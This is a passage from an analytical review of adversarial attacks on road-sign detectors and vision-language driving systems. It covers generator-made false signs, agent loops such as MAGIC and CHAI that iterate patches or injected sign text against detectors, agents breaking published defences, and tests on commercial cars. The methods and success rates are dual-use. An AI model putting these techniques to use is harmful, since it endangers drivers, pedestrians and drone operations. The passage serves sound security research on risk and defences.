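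A generator trained on millions of photographs might reproduce such details whenever a prompt names the object, whatever else the prompt asks for. Sato and colleagues tested this with two classifiers, one trained on ordinary pictures and the other on "robustified" pictures, which had been processed to remove the non-robust features. Each classifier correctly labelled 93% of the unaltered generated stop signs. When all four visible features had changed, the ordinary classifier still labelled 78% of the images as stop signs, and the robustified one 61%. One would expect this 17-point difference if the ordinary classifier relied partly on hidden details.

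But most of the difference comes from DALL-E 2, where the rates were 70% and 34%. For DeepFloyd IF, whose fully altered images fooled the detectors most often, they were 98% and 92%. If detectors accepted DeepFloyd IF's images mainly because of non-robust features, a classifier trained without those features should have rejected far more of the images. Either the images are accepted for another reason, such as visible traces of a stop sign that the prompt failed to remove, or the processing left many non-robust features in. The same test didn't work for horses because the robustified classifier couldn't recognise even the unaltered ones.

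*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* gives some reason to suspect the processing.

 

In that 2023 reply to Ilyas and colleagues, the supposedly robust features did little to make models robust when they were trained by methods other than learning from labels. The non-robust features were almost useless to such models, and adversarial images made against models trained one way transferred poorly to models trained another way. On this account, the hidden details are shortcuts specific to one way of training, so a detector trained differently might respond differently to a generator's pictures.

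Sato and colleagues also tested whether the generator and detector had learned the quirks of the same photographs. They split three small image collections in half and trained generators and classifiers on the same half or on different halves. Each classifier's accuracy on generated pictures differed by at most 4 percentage points between the two setups. Shared data is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, though this test used ordinary pictures with nothing removed. The team says its experiments do not establish the cause.

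### Lower rates in later tests

In *AngleRoCL*, Ji, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested text-only images from different viewing angles. They pasted stop-sign images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, with only the text or the pattern altered, into six street scenes and simulated every angle from −90 to 90 degrees. Averaged over angles, scenes and five detectors, the images were detected as stop signs 24% of the time. Most worked best from the front. Averages for individual scenes ranged from 13% to 36%, which fits the finding behind MAGIC, a framework of language-model agents, that surroundings weaken these patches. When 25 selected prints were placed by a real road and viewed from up to 70 degrees to either side, the average was 28%.

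Asking the generator in plain words for an image that works from every angle made the results worse. The team then trained a new "word", a string of numbers that the generator treats like part of the prompt. They ran YOLOv5 on the generated pictures at nine angles and adjusted the numbers over 50,000 steps. With the new word in the prompt, the average rose to 36% in simulation and 52% in print.

Ma and colleagues reported a still lower rate for text alone. They shrank the images to between 60 and 150 pixels across, tilted them by up to 15 degrees and pasted them onto street photographs 1,000 times. On average, eight detectors recognized 15% of the images as stop signs when the word "STOP" was missing and 46% when the generator had left it in. Sato's detectors had examined each generated image by itself, which probably explains much of the gap. Two of Sato's co-authors also worked on the later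 paper, so rivalry is a less likely reason.

The method that Ma and colleagues propose, DiffSign, brings the detector back. It searches for a picture that minimises

L = Lₛ + λ · L_d

L_d is large when the detector's confidence in the target sign is below the detection threshold, and zero once it is above that. L_s uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to measure how far the picture is from a description of the disguise, such as a painted ghost. The weight λ balances the two. Before each measurement, the program cuts out the object and pastes it into a street scene, because otherwise the search tends to produce small stop signs in the background.

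DiffSign had an average success rate of 83% against the same eight detectors, although it used only YOLOv5 as its surrogate. When the team left out L_d, the success rate for stop signs fell to 0.9%. When they left out L_s, it stayed at 89%, but the word "STOP" often reappeared. The attack therefore depended on the detector's feedback, while the text mainly maintained the disguise. For Chinese speed-limit signs, which Stable Diffusion 2.1 reproduces poorly, the rate was only 15% until the team gave the generator a picture of a real sign to start from.

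DiffSign's images, printed as 60 cm posters and filmed from up to 30 metres away, misled the surrogate in 83% of video frames. The stop-sign poster was weakest at night, at 48%. The team also drove two production vehicles past posters imitating a speed-limit sign and a "children crossing" sign, ten times for each arrangement, and the vehicle's display showed the false sign in 97% of the passes. This result is much stronger than that of the Tesla test, but the method needs a detector's gradients and a specialist to set it up.

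### The defences that Ma and colleagues tested

Defences that search for patches are less effective against natural-looking images, which contain no patch of noise to find. Ma and colleagues tested three such defences against DiffSign. NAPGuard, which uses a second detector to find and remove patches, left the attack's success rate almost unchanged at 83%. SAC, which masks suspicious regions, reduced it to 58%. NutNet, which looks for content that differs statistically from clean images, reduced it to 44%, but the system then detected only 4% of genuine signs, compared with 97% with NAPGuard. By the break-even rule of Raff and colleagues, a loss of detection as large as NutNet's would be worth accepting only if nearly every sign on the road were an attack.

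Simple filters such as blurring or JPEG compression blocked some attacks when applied strongly, but made the detector less accurate in general.

Checking the writing on a sign looks more promising. People rely on the word more than detectors do, so if a detector required the word, the attacker would have to restore it, and people would then notice the false sign. Sato and colleagues tried this with text-recognition software, which caught 92% of DeepFloyd IF's images with altered text and wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate ones. It caught as few as 40% when the prompt also changed another feature. ContraNet, a defence that compares an image's apparent meaning with the label, caught DiffSign's images without text but missed those with text. Checking the writing also doesn't help with fire hydrants or pedestrians, which have no word to check.

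### Newer generators

*A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026), which tests whether software can recognise generated pictures, reports that the 2026 generators GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2 follow prompts closely and produce pictures that are hard to tell from photographs. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Sato's experiment with these models, and the result is hard to predict. Among Sato's three generators, those that wrote words more accurately also had higher average detection rates, which suggests that better generators make more effective attacks. But a generator that follows every instruction may remove the traces of a stop sign that older models left in.

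### Which steps a prompt replaces

A text prompt replaces the third of the six steps in a printed attack, which is computing the pattern. Sato's generators took a few seconds per image, while DiffSign takes 27 minutes on a data-centre processor. The prompt also reduces the need for a surrogate. Sato and colleagues still used public detectors to choose what to print, but running a public detector is much easier than computing a gradient.

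Software can also help choose prompts. *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (2024) describes a program that varies the words of a prompt, keeps the versions whose pictures a classifier gets wrong, and repeats. The program needs no gradients, and the attack transferred to Midjourney and DALL·E 3 and to other classifiers. Specialists can also share their work with others. Anyone who has the file with AngleRoCL's trained word can load it into Stable Diffusion and add the word to a prompt. To a filter on the generator, that prompt would look like little more than a request for an oddly painted sign.

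None of these experiments tested novices. Computer-vision researchers wrote the prompts, ranked the images and held up the prints, and no study compared untrained people with and without a generator. The experiments also didn't show a text-only image stopping a car on the road. Ma and colleagues came closest, using a driving simulator in which the car made an unnecessary stop for DiffSign's image in all ten runs. It never stopped for the text-only images, mainly because it recognised them too late to react.

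## Experiments with language-model agents

In the experiments with image generators, people wrote the prompts, ran the detectors and decided what to try next. An agent framework is software that lets a language model do part of that work. It gives the model a goal and tools, such as an image generator and a detector, then returns the results and lets the model try again. This loop might replace some of a specialist's skill, much of which lies in knowing what to change after a failure.

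### A loop that designs and places a patch

*MAGIC* (Xing, Chung and colleagues, 2024) begins by showing that images made by prompt alone work less well in street scenes than on a black background. The team ran YOLOv5 twice on each of the altered stop signs published by Sato and colleagues, once on a black background and once in a street photograph, at the same position and size. On black, the detector reported a stop sign for 37% of the images. In three street scenes, the rate fell to between 12% and 17%. One image scored a confidence of 0.80 in one scene and went undetected in another. When the team moved the more successful images around, large ones worked about equally well everywhere, but the effect of small ones depended on where they were placed.

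MAGIC therefore searches for a patch that suits its surroundings. The user supplies a photograph of the scene and states the error to cause. Three agents, all running on GPT-4o with different instructions, then take turns. The first writes a description for Stable Diffusion 2, which produces the patch. The second receives the photograph with its elements numbered and picks a plausible place and size, and the software pastes the patch in. The third runs the detector on the result. It also has a language model play a human observer and rate from 0 to 1 how natural the patch looks. The loop stops when

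detector confidence ≥ θ and naturalness score ≥ δ

where the researchers set the thresholds θ and δ in advance. Otherwise the third agent suggests changes and the first writes a new description.

For the version presented at the 2026 AAAI conference, Xing and colleagues tested the loop on six street photographs from car-mounted cameras, with 50 patches for each. A patch succeeded if the detector reported a stop sign with at least 50% confidence. The table averages the success rates over the six scenes.

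| Patches | YOLOv5 | RT-DETR | YOLOv10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older gradient-based patches (better of two sets) | 11% | 11% | 8% |
| Sato's images, all four features changed, random place | 5% | 14% | 3% |
| Sato's images, only the text changed, random place | 42% | 62% | 28% |
| The same images, place chosen by the agent | 45% | 64% | 34% |
| Full MAGIC loop | 80% | 91% | 82% |

Choosing a better place for Sato's images helped only a little. The detector's feedback helped much more when the team tested parts of the loop separately in two of the scenes. Patches from the first agent alone succeeded 3% and 1% of the time, and adding the placement agent raised both rates to only 5%. Adding the detector's feedback to the first agent raised them to 45% and 50%, and the full loop reached 81% and 84%. Without feedback, GPT-4o's patches did far worse than the text-only images from Sato's hand-written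 prompts, which succeeded 44% and 50% of the time in the same two scenes. The loop made up for this by measuring each attempt and discarding the failures. When the team required 80% confidence instead of 50%, the loop's average success in the first scene fell from 81% to 59%.

The simulated observer is a poor substitute for people. It was instructed to judge the patch's location and size, not whether a person would take the patch for a real stop sign. The first agent's instructions called for something people would see as abstract art, but nothing in the loop tested whether the generator produced it. This matters because Ma and colleagues found that a leftover "STOP" roughly tripled the success of text-only images. MAGIC's patches received average naturalness scores of 0.89 to 0.99, but the loop had selected them for high scores, and the paper reports no human survey like those by Sato and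 Ma.

Xing and colleagues also printed patches and photographed them at a bus bay, beside a road near a college and in a few other places, out of view of passing vehicles. In the photographs, detectors reported stop signs, generally with lower confidence than in the digital tests, and YOLOv10 was harder to fool than the other two. These individual cases show that the patches can still work after printing, but without a count of attempts they give no success rate. The researchers did not test the patches in bad weather or darkness.

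In a six-step printed attack, the loop computes the pattern (step three), chooses where the patch will go (part of step five) and checks the result only on a screen (step six). A person still chooses the goal, supplies the detector and the photograph, prints the patch, puts it up and checks the result on site. Getting detectors was easy here because all three that the team used are public and run from a standard software package. An attacker targeting a private system would have to use a surrogate detector in the loop.

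### Searching for words that a model obeys

A system that uses a vision-language model to make decisions can be easier to attack because the attacker can give it written instructions. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search for sign text that makes a drone or vehicle do what the attacker wants. Simply putting up a sign with an instruction often fails. In one of their examples, a driving system correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to proceed, but slightly changing the sign's colours changed the decision.

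The attacker doesn't know exactly which picture the camera will take, so the search looks for one sign that works in many photographs of the scene:

maximise over π the sum over i of 1[ f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ ]

Iᵢ is a photograph, π is the sign's wording and colours, and g(Iᵢ, π) is the photograph with the sign pasted in. The operator's instructions are p, the model's answer is f, and yᵢ is the answer the attacker wants. The bracket is 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of photographs in which the attack works. The search needs only the model's answers, not its gradients.

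The attack runs in two stages because there are too many possible phrases to try each one in every colour. In the first stage, GPT-4 receives a description of the task, the operator's instructions and the attacker's aim, and proposes a short command. Software adds the phrase to the photographs in plain, high-contrast lettering, queries the target model and reports how well the phrase worked to GPT-4, which then proposes another, until there is a list of ten. In the second stage, an optimiser, the cross-entropy method, draws random combinations of phrase and colours, keeps the best and makes similar combinations more likely in the next draw. It then repeats the process.

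The team tested the signs on three tasks. A drone had to choose an empty rooftop over a crowded one for an emergency landing. DriveLM, a driving system that puts a series of questions to a vision-language model about six camera views, had to choose the car's next action. CloudTrack, a drone tracker, had to find a particular police car. Each task ran on GPT-4o and on InternVL, a smaller model with public weights. On the photographs used in the search, the signs produced the attacker's answer from GPT-4o in 72.8% of drone landings and 81.8% of DriveLM decisions. The results on new photographs were almost the same, so the signs had not merely fitted the first set:

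| Task, new photographs | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| DriveLM | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| CloudTrack | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

InternVL gave the attacker's answer in a third of the DriveLM cases even without a sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues attribute the stronger effect on GPT-4o to its better reading. If so, improving a model's ordinary performance would make this attack easier.

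The wording contributed more than the colours. For GPT-4o's drone landings, a poorly chosen phrase in optimised colours succeeded 6% of the time, phrases from the list in plain colours 26%, and the full method 73%. Some systems seem to follow almost any sensible wording, while others seem to require a search. In CloudTrack, the listed phrases in plain colours already succeeded 87% of the time. SceneTAP, an earlier method in which a language model chooses the text and its position in a single attempt, succeeded 77% of the time there but only 6% on the landing task.

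Conventional patches did much worse. The team used full access to a third vision-language model to compute one for the landing task. It succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the picture and 40% when it covered 64%, which would be impractically large for a roof. Against this kind of target, a short phrase can be more effective than a pattern that takes a specialist to compute.

The photographs test one decision at a time, so the team also let a simulated drone fly a full approach. The drone always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign, but with the sign it went to the unsafe one in 92% of runs, even though the angle and the light kept changing.

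In the physical test, a second car blocked the path of a small robotic car, and the correct order was to stop. The team attached a printed sign to the second car or placed it nearby, then photographed the scene with the first car's camera from different positions and in different light. GPT-4o ordered the car to proceed in 88% of cases with the sign on the other car and 93% with the sign beside it, compared with 4% without a sign. For InternVL, the corresponding rates were 54% and 42%, compared with 17% without a sign. One GPT-4o answer included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but then treated the sign as evidence that it was safe. A better detector would not have prevented this error, because the model had already detected the obstacle.

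These figures count orders the model gave in a laboratory, and they assume that the attacker knows the operator's instructions. Burbano and colleagues argue that such instructions often leak or appear in product documents. The more important assumption is that the attacker can query the same model. If a drone runs on a commercial model, any paying customer can query it, and the second of the six steps, getting a model to work against, becomes almost trivial. A manufacturer that trains its own model and keeps it private removes that advantage. Burbano and colleagues tested only unmodified general-purpose models.

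Telling the model to ignore all writing would block the attack, but a car has to obey some signs that strangers hold up, such as a road worker's. The model therefore has to judge whether an instruction makes sense in the circumstances, and GPT-4o failed to do this in its answer about the collision.

### Agents that write or tune the attack

Other frameworks modify the attack algorithm itself. *L-AutoDA* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to improve attacks on classifiers that reveal only their final label. Such an attack starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original image, keeping each change that leaves the label wrong. GPT-3.5 wrote the function that chooses the next step, which is the hard part, and the researchers wrote the rest of the program.

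The search imitated evolution over 20 generations. GPT-3.5 wrote ten versions of the function, a test program scored them, and the model then combined pairs of good versions or altered single ones. The score was the average distance between the original and the altered image after 8,000 queries, measured on eight small pictures. The winning function was a few lines long. An attack succeeded if the final image differed from the original by less than a set limit. With 10,000 queries, the winning function succeeded on 80.3% of 1,000 other pictures, compared with 65.5% for the better of two published attacks.

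With 5,000 queries, however, the new attack succeeded in 0.5% of cases, compared with 26.2% for the published one. The evolved function was scored on its results after thousands of queries, and it performed well there but was nearly useless before that point. According to NIST, recent attacks of this type need fewer than 1,000 queries, so a service that limits attempts would stop this one long before it became effective.

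Guo and colleagues estimate that their method requires one or two days and no expertise, while manual design requires one or two months and knowledge of the field. They did not test this estimate on anyone. A user would still need the program template, the test code and the instructions to GPT-3.5, all of which the researchers supplied.

*ARMOR* (Lee, Korgialas and colleagues, 2026) combines three existing attacks to target deepfake detectors, which classify images as real or generated. A vision-language model describes the image, and language models adjust the settings of each attack. Another program blends the three resulting patterns and scores the blend. If progress stalls, the framework permits larger or more visible changes to the image.

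On 710 generated images, ARMOR fooled both of its surrogate models every time, and the target model, which had a different architecture, in 39.6% of cases. The next best method fooled the target in 19.6% of cases. A plain average of the three patterns did so in only 1%, so the adjustment and blending were essential. The comparison between methods is uneven, because ARMOR's formula for scoring each blend includes the target's own confidence, while several of the rival methods never query the target. Lee and colleagues nonetheless call the target "blind" and say the attacker has no access to it. ARMOR's result is therefore better evidence of what an agent can do with feedback than of transfer to an unknown model, and a fraudster who sees only "accepted" or "rejected" would get less feedback than ARMOR did.

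The language models in L-AutoDA and ARMOR filled gaps in programs that specialists had designed. Coding agents have since taken on more of the design. By 2026, one had produced algorithms that clearly outperformed the published ones at attacking language models, as Panfilov, Romov and colleagues report in *Claudini*.

### Breaking published defences

It is hard to tell from these projects how much expertise the agents supplied, because each team chose its own task and built its own tools for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on breaking defences that other researchers have published, which is a job specialists in the field do. Each defence is an image classifier with some protection against adversarial changes. The agent receives the classifier's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how far any pixel may change. It can also have the paper describing the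 defence, though this didn't help in early trials. It must alter the images within the limit so that the classifier mislabels them.

A program can score the result without an expert's help by running the defended classifier on the altered images and counting the correct answers. The team treated a defence as broken if its accuracy fell below half of the normal figure, so a classifier that is usually right 90% of the time has to drop below 45%. Scoring doesn't depend on how the agent found the changes and doesn't require a reference solution. Many tests of AI agents use puzzles as a stand-in for real work, but here the agent has to produce the altered images that a researcher would want. The team may have run some defences in a simplified form or with poor settings, so a break in the benchmark does not prove that the original defence is worthless.

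Carlini and colleagues collected the defences by searching about 612,000 preprints and narrowing them down to 211 papers with suitable, sufficiently varied defences and public code. Most of the code still did not run after a few hours' work, which left 46 papers with 51 working defences, some of them different versions of the same idea. The team added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be short and easy to analyse. The two sets of defences use similar methods, so comparing them shows how much of the difficulty comes from the code.

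General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The team then wrote an agent that followed the procedure a specialist would use, in four tasks. In the first results, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got this far with the 51 research defences:

| Task | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier on an image and get its confidences | 31 |
| Rewrite it so that a gradient can pass through | 22 |
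| Use the gradient for a one-step attack | 13 |
| Extend this to an attack with many small steps | 11 |

The 11 successes amount to 21%, the best score at the time. The agent failed most often at the first task, which is ordinary programming. Many defences altered the image in complicated ways before classifying it, and the agent couldn't reproduce this in the required form. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version lacked. The second task is closer to the specialist's work, and Chen and colleagues had to do much the same for Faster R-CNN. In one case the agent appeared to complete this task but had written a false gradient unrelated to the classifier. The program ran without errors, but the attack had no useful direction to follow.

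The textbook defences were much easier to break than the research defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, broke 18 of the 24 textbook defences (75%) but only 13% of the research defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 textbook defences (54%) but did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the research defences. A high score on the textbook defences was therefore a poor predictor of performance on real code.

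The version that Carlini and colleagues published at the ICML conference in July 2025 reported considerable progress. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the research defences and 79% of the textbook ones, while an ensemble of agents broke 37% and 87%. Opus 4 scored hardly higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the textbook defences, but more than twice as high on the research defences. The improvement was in handling real code, which had been the main obstacle.

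All of these models have long been superseded. The project's public page of run logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it doesn't show how current agents perform. Agents have become much better at programming since then, and a current one would very probably break more of the defences.

An agent with a perfect score on the benchmark would still have shown only part of what an attack on a street camera requires. The benchmark provides full access to the classifier and accepts image files, so it tests the third of the six steps and an on-screen version of the sixth. A manufacturer's tester works under similar conditions. In the March 2025 runs, an attempt on one defence cost between about $0.50 and $4. Over thirty published defences have failed under later analysis, and at that price an agent could expose some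 weak defences before anyone relies on them.

### What a trial with novices would measure

Specialists set up the agents in all of these projects. MAGIC's instructions include rules on how such attacks work, and the *AutoAdvExBench* agent succeeded only after researchers had divided the job into the right tasks. But this expertise has to be built into the software only once. Burbano and colleagues published their code, so the next user starts from their finished search. That user still has to install the code, adapt it to another target and notice when it has gone wrong. An expert would probably spot an error like the false gradient, but a beginner might assume that the program works because it runs.

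None of the five teams tested whether untrained people could use their tools, so they did not measure uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with a tool than without it. Researchers could do so by recruiting people with no background in machine learning and assigning them at random to two groups. Both groups would have the internet and the older attack libraries, and one would also have an agent. If the control group lacked those libraries, researchers would credit the agent with work that software had already automated by 2020. A third group, given a finished framework such as MAGIC, would show whether the barrier is designing the attack or using the tool. A few specialists doing the same task would provide an upper reference point.

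Participants would have to attempt the whole task, on a closed site and against a target they can't inspect. Researchers would record how many people complete each of the six steps, as *AutoAdvExBench* did for its four tasks, and how long they take. They would also need to distinguish patches that work on the participant's own surrogate from patches that work on the hidden target. If nearly everyone in the agent group produced a pattern but nearly every pattern failed on the target, the agent would have helped with the third step without making an attack much more likely.

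Such a trial would measure the share of people able to attempt an attack, which was only assumed in the earlier hypothetical count. In that example, software raised the share from 0.1% to 20%. A trial of ordinary size could confirm the 20% but hardly the 0.1%. If one person in a thousand can manage without help, a control group of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing nobody who can. Zero successes would still be compatible with a true share of up to about 3%. If 20 of 100 people with an agent then succeeded, the researchers could conclude that the agent had raised the share roughly sevenfold or more, but they couldn't tell a sevenfold increase from the 200-fold increase in the example.

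## Tests on commercial vehicles and other working systems

A pattern from an image generator or an agent still has to fool a product whose software the attacker can't examine. For years, hardly anyone tested whether published attacks could do this. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six earlier studies that fooled sign detectors with printed patches or posters. Four tested no commercial vehicle, and the other two tested one vehicle model each. One of those was the Tesla Model 3 that displayed most of Sato's prints as stop signs.

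### Four cars on a rooftop

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four car models with cameras that read road signs. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they name five models, one of them a decoy: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30 from 2023, and the Hyundai Tucson from 2024. They don't say which result belongs to which car.

Car 1 recognises only stop signs, Car 2 recognises both stop signs and speed limits, and Cars 3 and 4 recognise only speed limits. Wang and colleagues tested each of these five functions against three published hiding attacks, by Eykholt and colleagues (2018), Zhao and colleagues, and Jia and colleagues (2022). They computed each attack on two public surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for a total of 30 combinations. They rebuilt the attacks with advice from the inventors, because none of the original teams had released code.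 On the original test models, two of the rebuilt attacks worked about as well as the published ones, and the third worked better.

The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. The team drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, the speed limit there. An attack counted as successful if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, meaning before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed-limit sign. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

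| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations tested | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 10 | 1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 10 | 1 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 10 | 0 |
| All three | 51.6% (average) | 30 | 2 (6.67%) |

Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from Car 2 and worked in all three runs. The same car read every altered speed-limit sign correctly. The attack by Jia and colleagues had the best published transfer rate and had previously fooled a commercial vehicle of an unnamed model, but it failed on all four cars in this test.

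Car 2's stop-sign function failed against two of the six patterns, and the other four functions resisted all six, so the 6.67% figure is not the chance of fooling any given car. An attacker who picked a car and a pattern at random would usually fail, but one who tried all six patterns on Car 2's stop-sign function would succeed. Each combination was run only three times, and a pattern that works 30% of the time would fail all three runs about a third of the time. But the 28 unsuccessful combinations add up to 84 runs without a success, so it is unlikely that many of them were moderately effective.

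Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. I think "at least" is too strong, because the estimate counts every car sold by all five brands, including the decoy brand, and assumes that a brand's other models behave like the one tested.

Car 2's weakness is hard to explain. The patch by Eykholt and colleagues had transferred to other research models less than 20% of the time, yet it fooled this car in every run. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, or that long development times leave older models in new cars. They couldn't check either explanation without access to the software. They reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

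### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues propose that many hiding attacks fail because the car keeps a sign in memory once it has detected it. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, took the sign away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still behaved as though the sign were there after 60 seconds, and dropped it from memory only after passing its position. Car 1 showed no such memory. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one video frame to the next, typically keeps an object for at most three seconds.

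With this kind of memory, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once. If there are m such moments, and fⱼ is the attack's chance of success at moment j, then

hiding attack succeeds overall: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing attack succeeds overall: 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

The number of moments is m = d/(v·t), where d is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v is the car's speed and t is the time it needs to register a sign. At 30 mph, a car that can detect a sign from 30 metres away and needs just over a fifth of a second to register it has about ten moments.

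Suppose a hiding attack has a 90% chance of working at each of ten moments and must work at all of them. It succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An appearing attack that has only a 10% chance at each moment but needs to work just once succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The appearing attack is almost twice as likely to work on the car, even though it does much worse in a frame-by-frame test.

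This calculation assumes that the moments are independent, so that success at one moment doesn't change the chance of success at the next. In practice, the moments share the same print, light and detector, so successes and failures tend to cluster. If every moment in an attack had the same outcome, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the appearing attack 10%. The true figures probably lie between these and the ones that assume independence. Wang and colleagues' formulas also assume independence.

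An average can also conceal a distance at which the attack hardly works. Wang and colleagues printed the three hiding attacks, filmed them outdoors and ran the detectors each attack was designed to fool on the footage. The table shows how often the detector missed the stop sign.

| Distance | Eykholt and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 42% | 85% | 89% |
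| 5–10 m | 10% | 57% | 57% |
| 10–15 m | 24% | 82% | 14% |
| 15–20 m | 65% | 99% | 3% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 100% | 48% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Average | 57% | 87% | 48% |
| Calculated success against a car with memory | 7% | 45% | 5% |

The attack by Eykholt and colleagues almost always works beyond 20 metres, but the car needs only one good view of the sign, and it gets that at 5 to 10 metres. These attacks were made with white-box access to the detector, so better transfer between models would not have fixed this weakness at close range.

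Memory may explain some of the low success rate on the four cars, but not all of it. When Wang and colleagues tried the hiding attacks on six other public detectors, the average success rate was 39% by frame and 13% after they allowed for memory. The 13% is much closer to the 6.67% from the cars. But Car 1 resisted all six patterns without memory, and the only car that the attacks fooled, Car 2, has memory. The cars' detectors may also differ more from the surrogates than other research models do.

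### Why weak false signs may be enough

Most attacks made with image generators are appearing attacks, and a perception system's memory helps them succeed. Zhao and colleagues published one hiding attack and one appearing attack, which Wang and colleagues compared. With white-box access, the hiding attack's success rate, measured frame by frame, was about three times that of the appearing attack. When memory was included, the appearing attack succeeded 88% of the time and the hiding attack 45%. These rates fell to 64% and 12% when the attacks had to transfer to other detectors.

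Memory also reduces the value of a specialist's refinements. One published technique nests a small pattern inside a larger one so that a false sign works at both short and long range. It raised the per-frame success rate by 22 percentage points. Against a car with memory, however, the calculated success rate rose only from 98% to 100%, so an attacker unable to design the nested pattern would have done almost as well.

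By the same arithmetic, the text-only images that Ma and colleagues found to work 15% of the time would succeed in 80% of approaches with ten independent chances. That figure is probably far too high, because the car in Ma's driving simulator usually recognised the images too late to stop. Only detections early enough to affect the car's behaviour should count towards m. Wang and colleagues did not test appearing attacks on their four cars, so the advantage that memory gives such attacks has been calculated but not measured in their road tests.

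A manufacturer could require more than one detection before the car stores a sign. The following hypothetical table again assumes ten independent moments. At each moment, a hiding attack has a 90% chance of working and an appearing attack has a 10% chance.

| Detections needed before the car remembers | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 65% |
| 2 | 74% | 26% |
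| 3 | 93% | 7% |

The two columns always add up to 100% because the car receives the same evidence in both cases, a stop sign detected one time in ten. No rule that only counts detections can distinguish a real sign under attack from a false one. The manufacturer has to decide whether it is worse to miss a real stop sign and risk a collision at a junction, or to stop needlessly for a false one with traffic behind. The choice of threshold has little effect on ordinary signs, because the car detects them at nearly every moment and they meet any of these thresholds.

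### Transfer between driving models

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model to describe the scene and recommend an action. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a patch made for one such model also works on others. The tests used three research models with public code (Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD) in the CARLA driving simulator.

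In one scene, the car approaches a pedestrian on a crossing, and the patch replaces an advertisement on a bus shelter. The attack succeeds in a frame if the model recommends driving on. In the other scene, the patch is on a motorway billboard and is meant to make the model turn right, into a concrete barrier. The team developed each patch without gradients, using about 6,000 queries. They changed the patch at random, queried the model, and kept moving in the directions that brought its answer closer to the dangerous one.

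At the crossing, patches succeeded in 72% to 84% of frames on the model they were made for and in 58% to 72% on the other two. On the motorway, the corresponding ranges were 74% to 86% and 62% to 74%. Without a patch, the models rarely recommended the dangerous action. A companion study, *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026), reports a baseline of 4% to 6%. Errors in that study lasted an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, or three to four seconds, so a system that ignores brief errors would not have filtered them out.

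These transfer rates are roughly ten times the 6.67% from the commercial cars, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect. The driving models are public and have similar components, and the patches were tested only in a simulator, where no printer or physical camera could degrade them. The team ran each pairing of patch and model only five times per scene. The baseline runs had no patch, so they don't show how much of the effect a large, strange picture would have had without optimisation. The results do show that using a different model from one's competitors is weak protection if the models process images in similar ways. Fernandez and colleagues attribute 77% to 82% of the vulnerability to the component that turns the image into numbers before the language model processes it.

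### Stripes that change the apparent distance

Some attacks on working hardware need no model, surrogate or generator. In September, the University of Florida (2026) reported in *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* that plain repeated patterns such as stripes can make a vehicle or robot misjudge distance.

The weakness is in stereo vision, which estimates distance with two cameras side by side. The software finds the same point in the left and right images and measures how far it has shifted between them. Nearby points shift more than distant ones:

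distance = focal length × gap between the cameras / shift

In a hypothetical camera pair with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 0.3 metres, a point 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels between the two images. If the point is on one of a series of identical stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, the software may match it to the next stripe on either side. It would then measure a shift of 40 or 20 pixels and place the object at 7.5 or 15 metres, respectively.

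In the driving test, the Florida team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of an autonomous vehicle behind it underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that the same error can occur without an attacker, because fences and other regular structures also have repeating patterns. Her team and two Japanese universities tested several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models and found the weakness in all of them.

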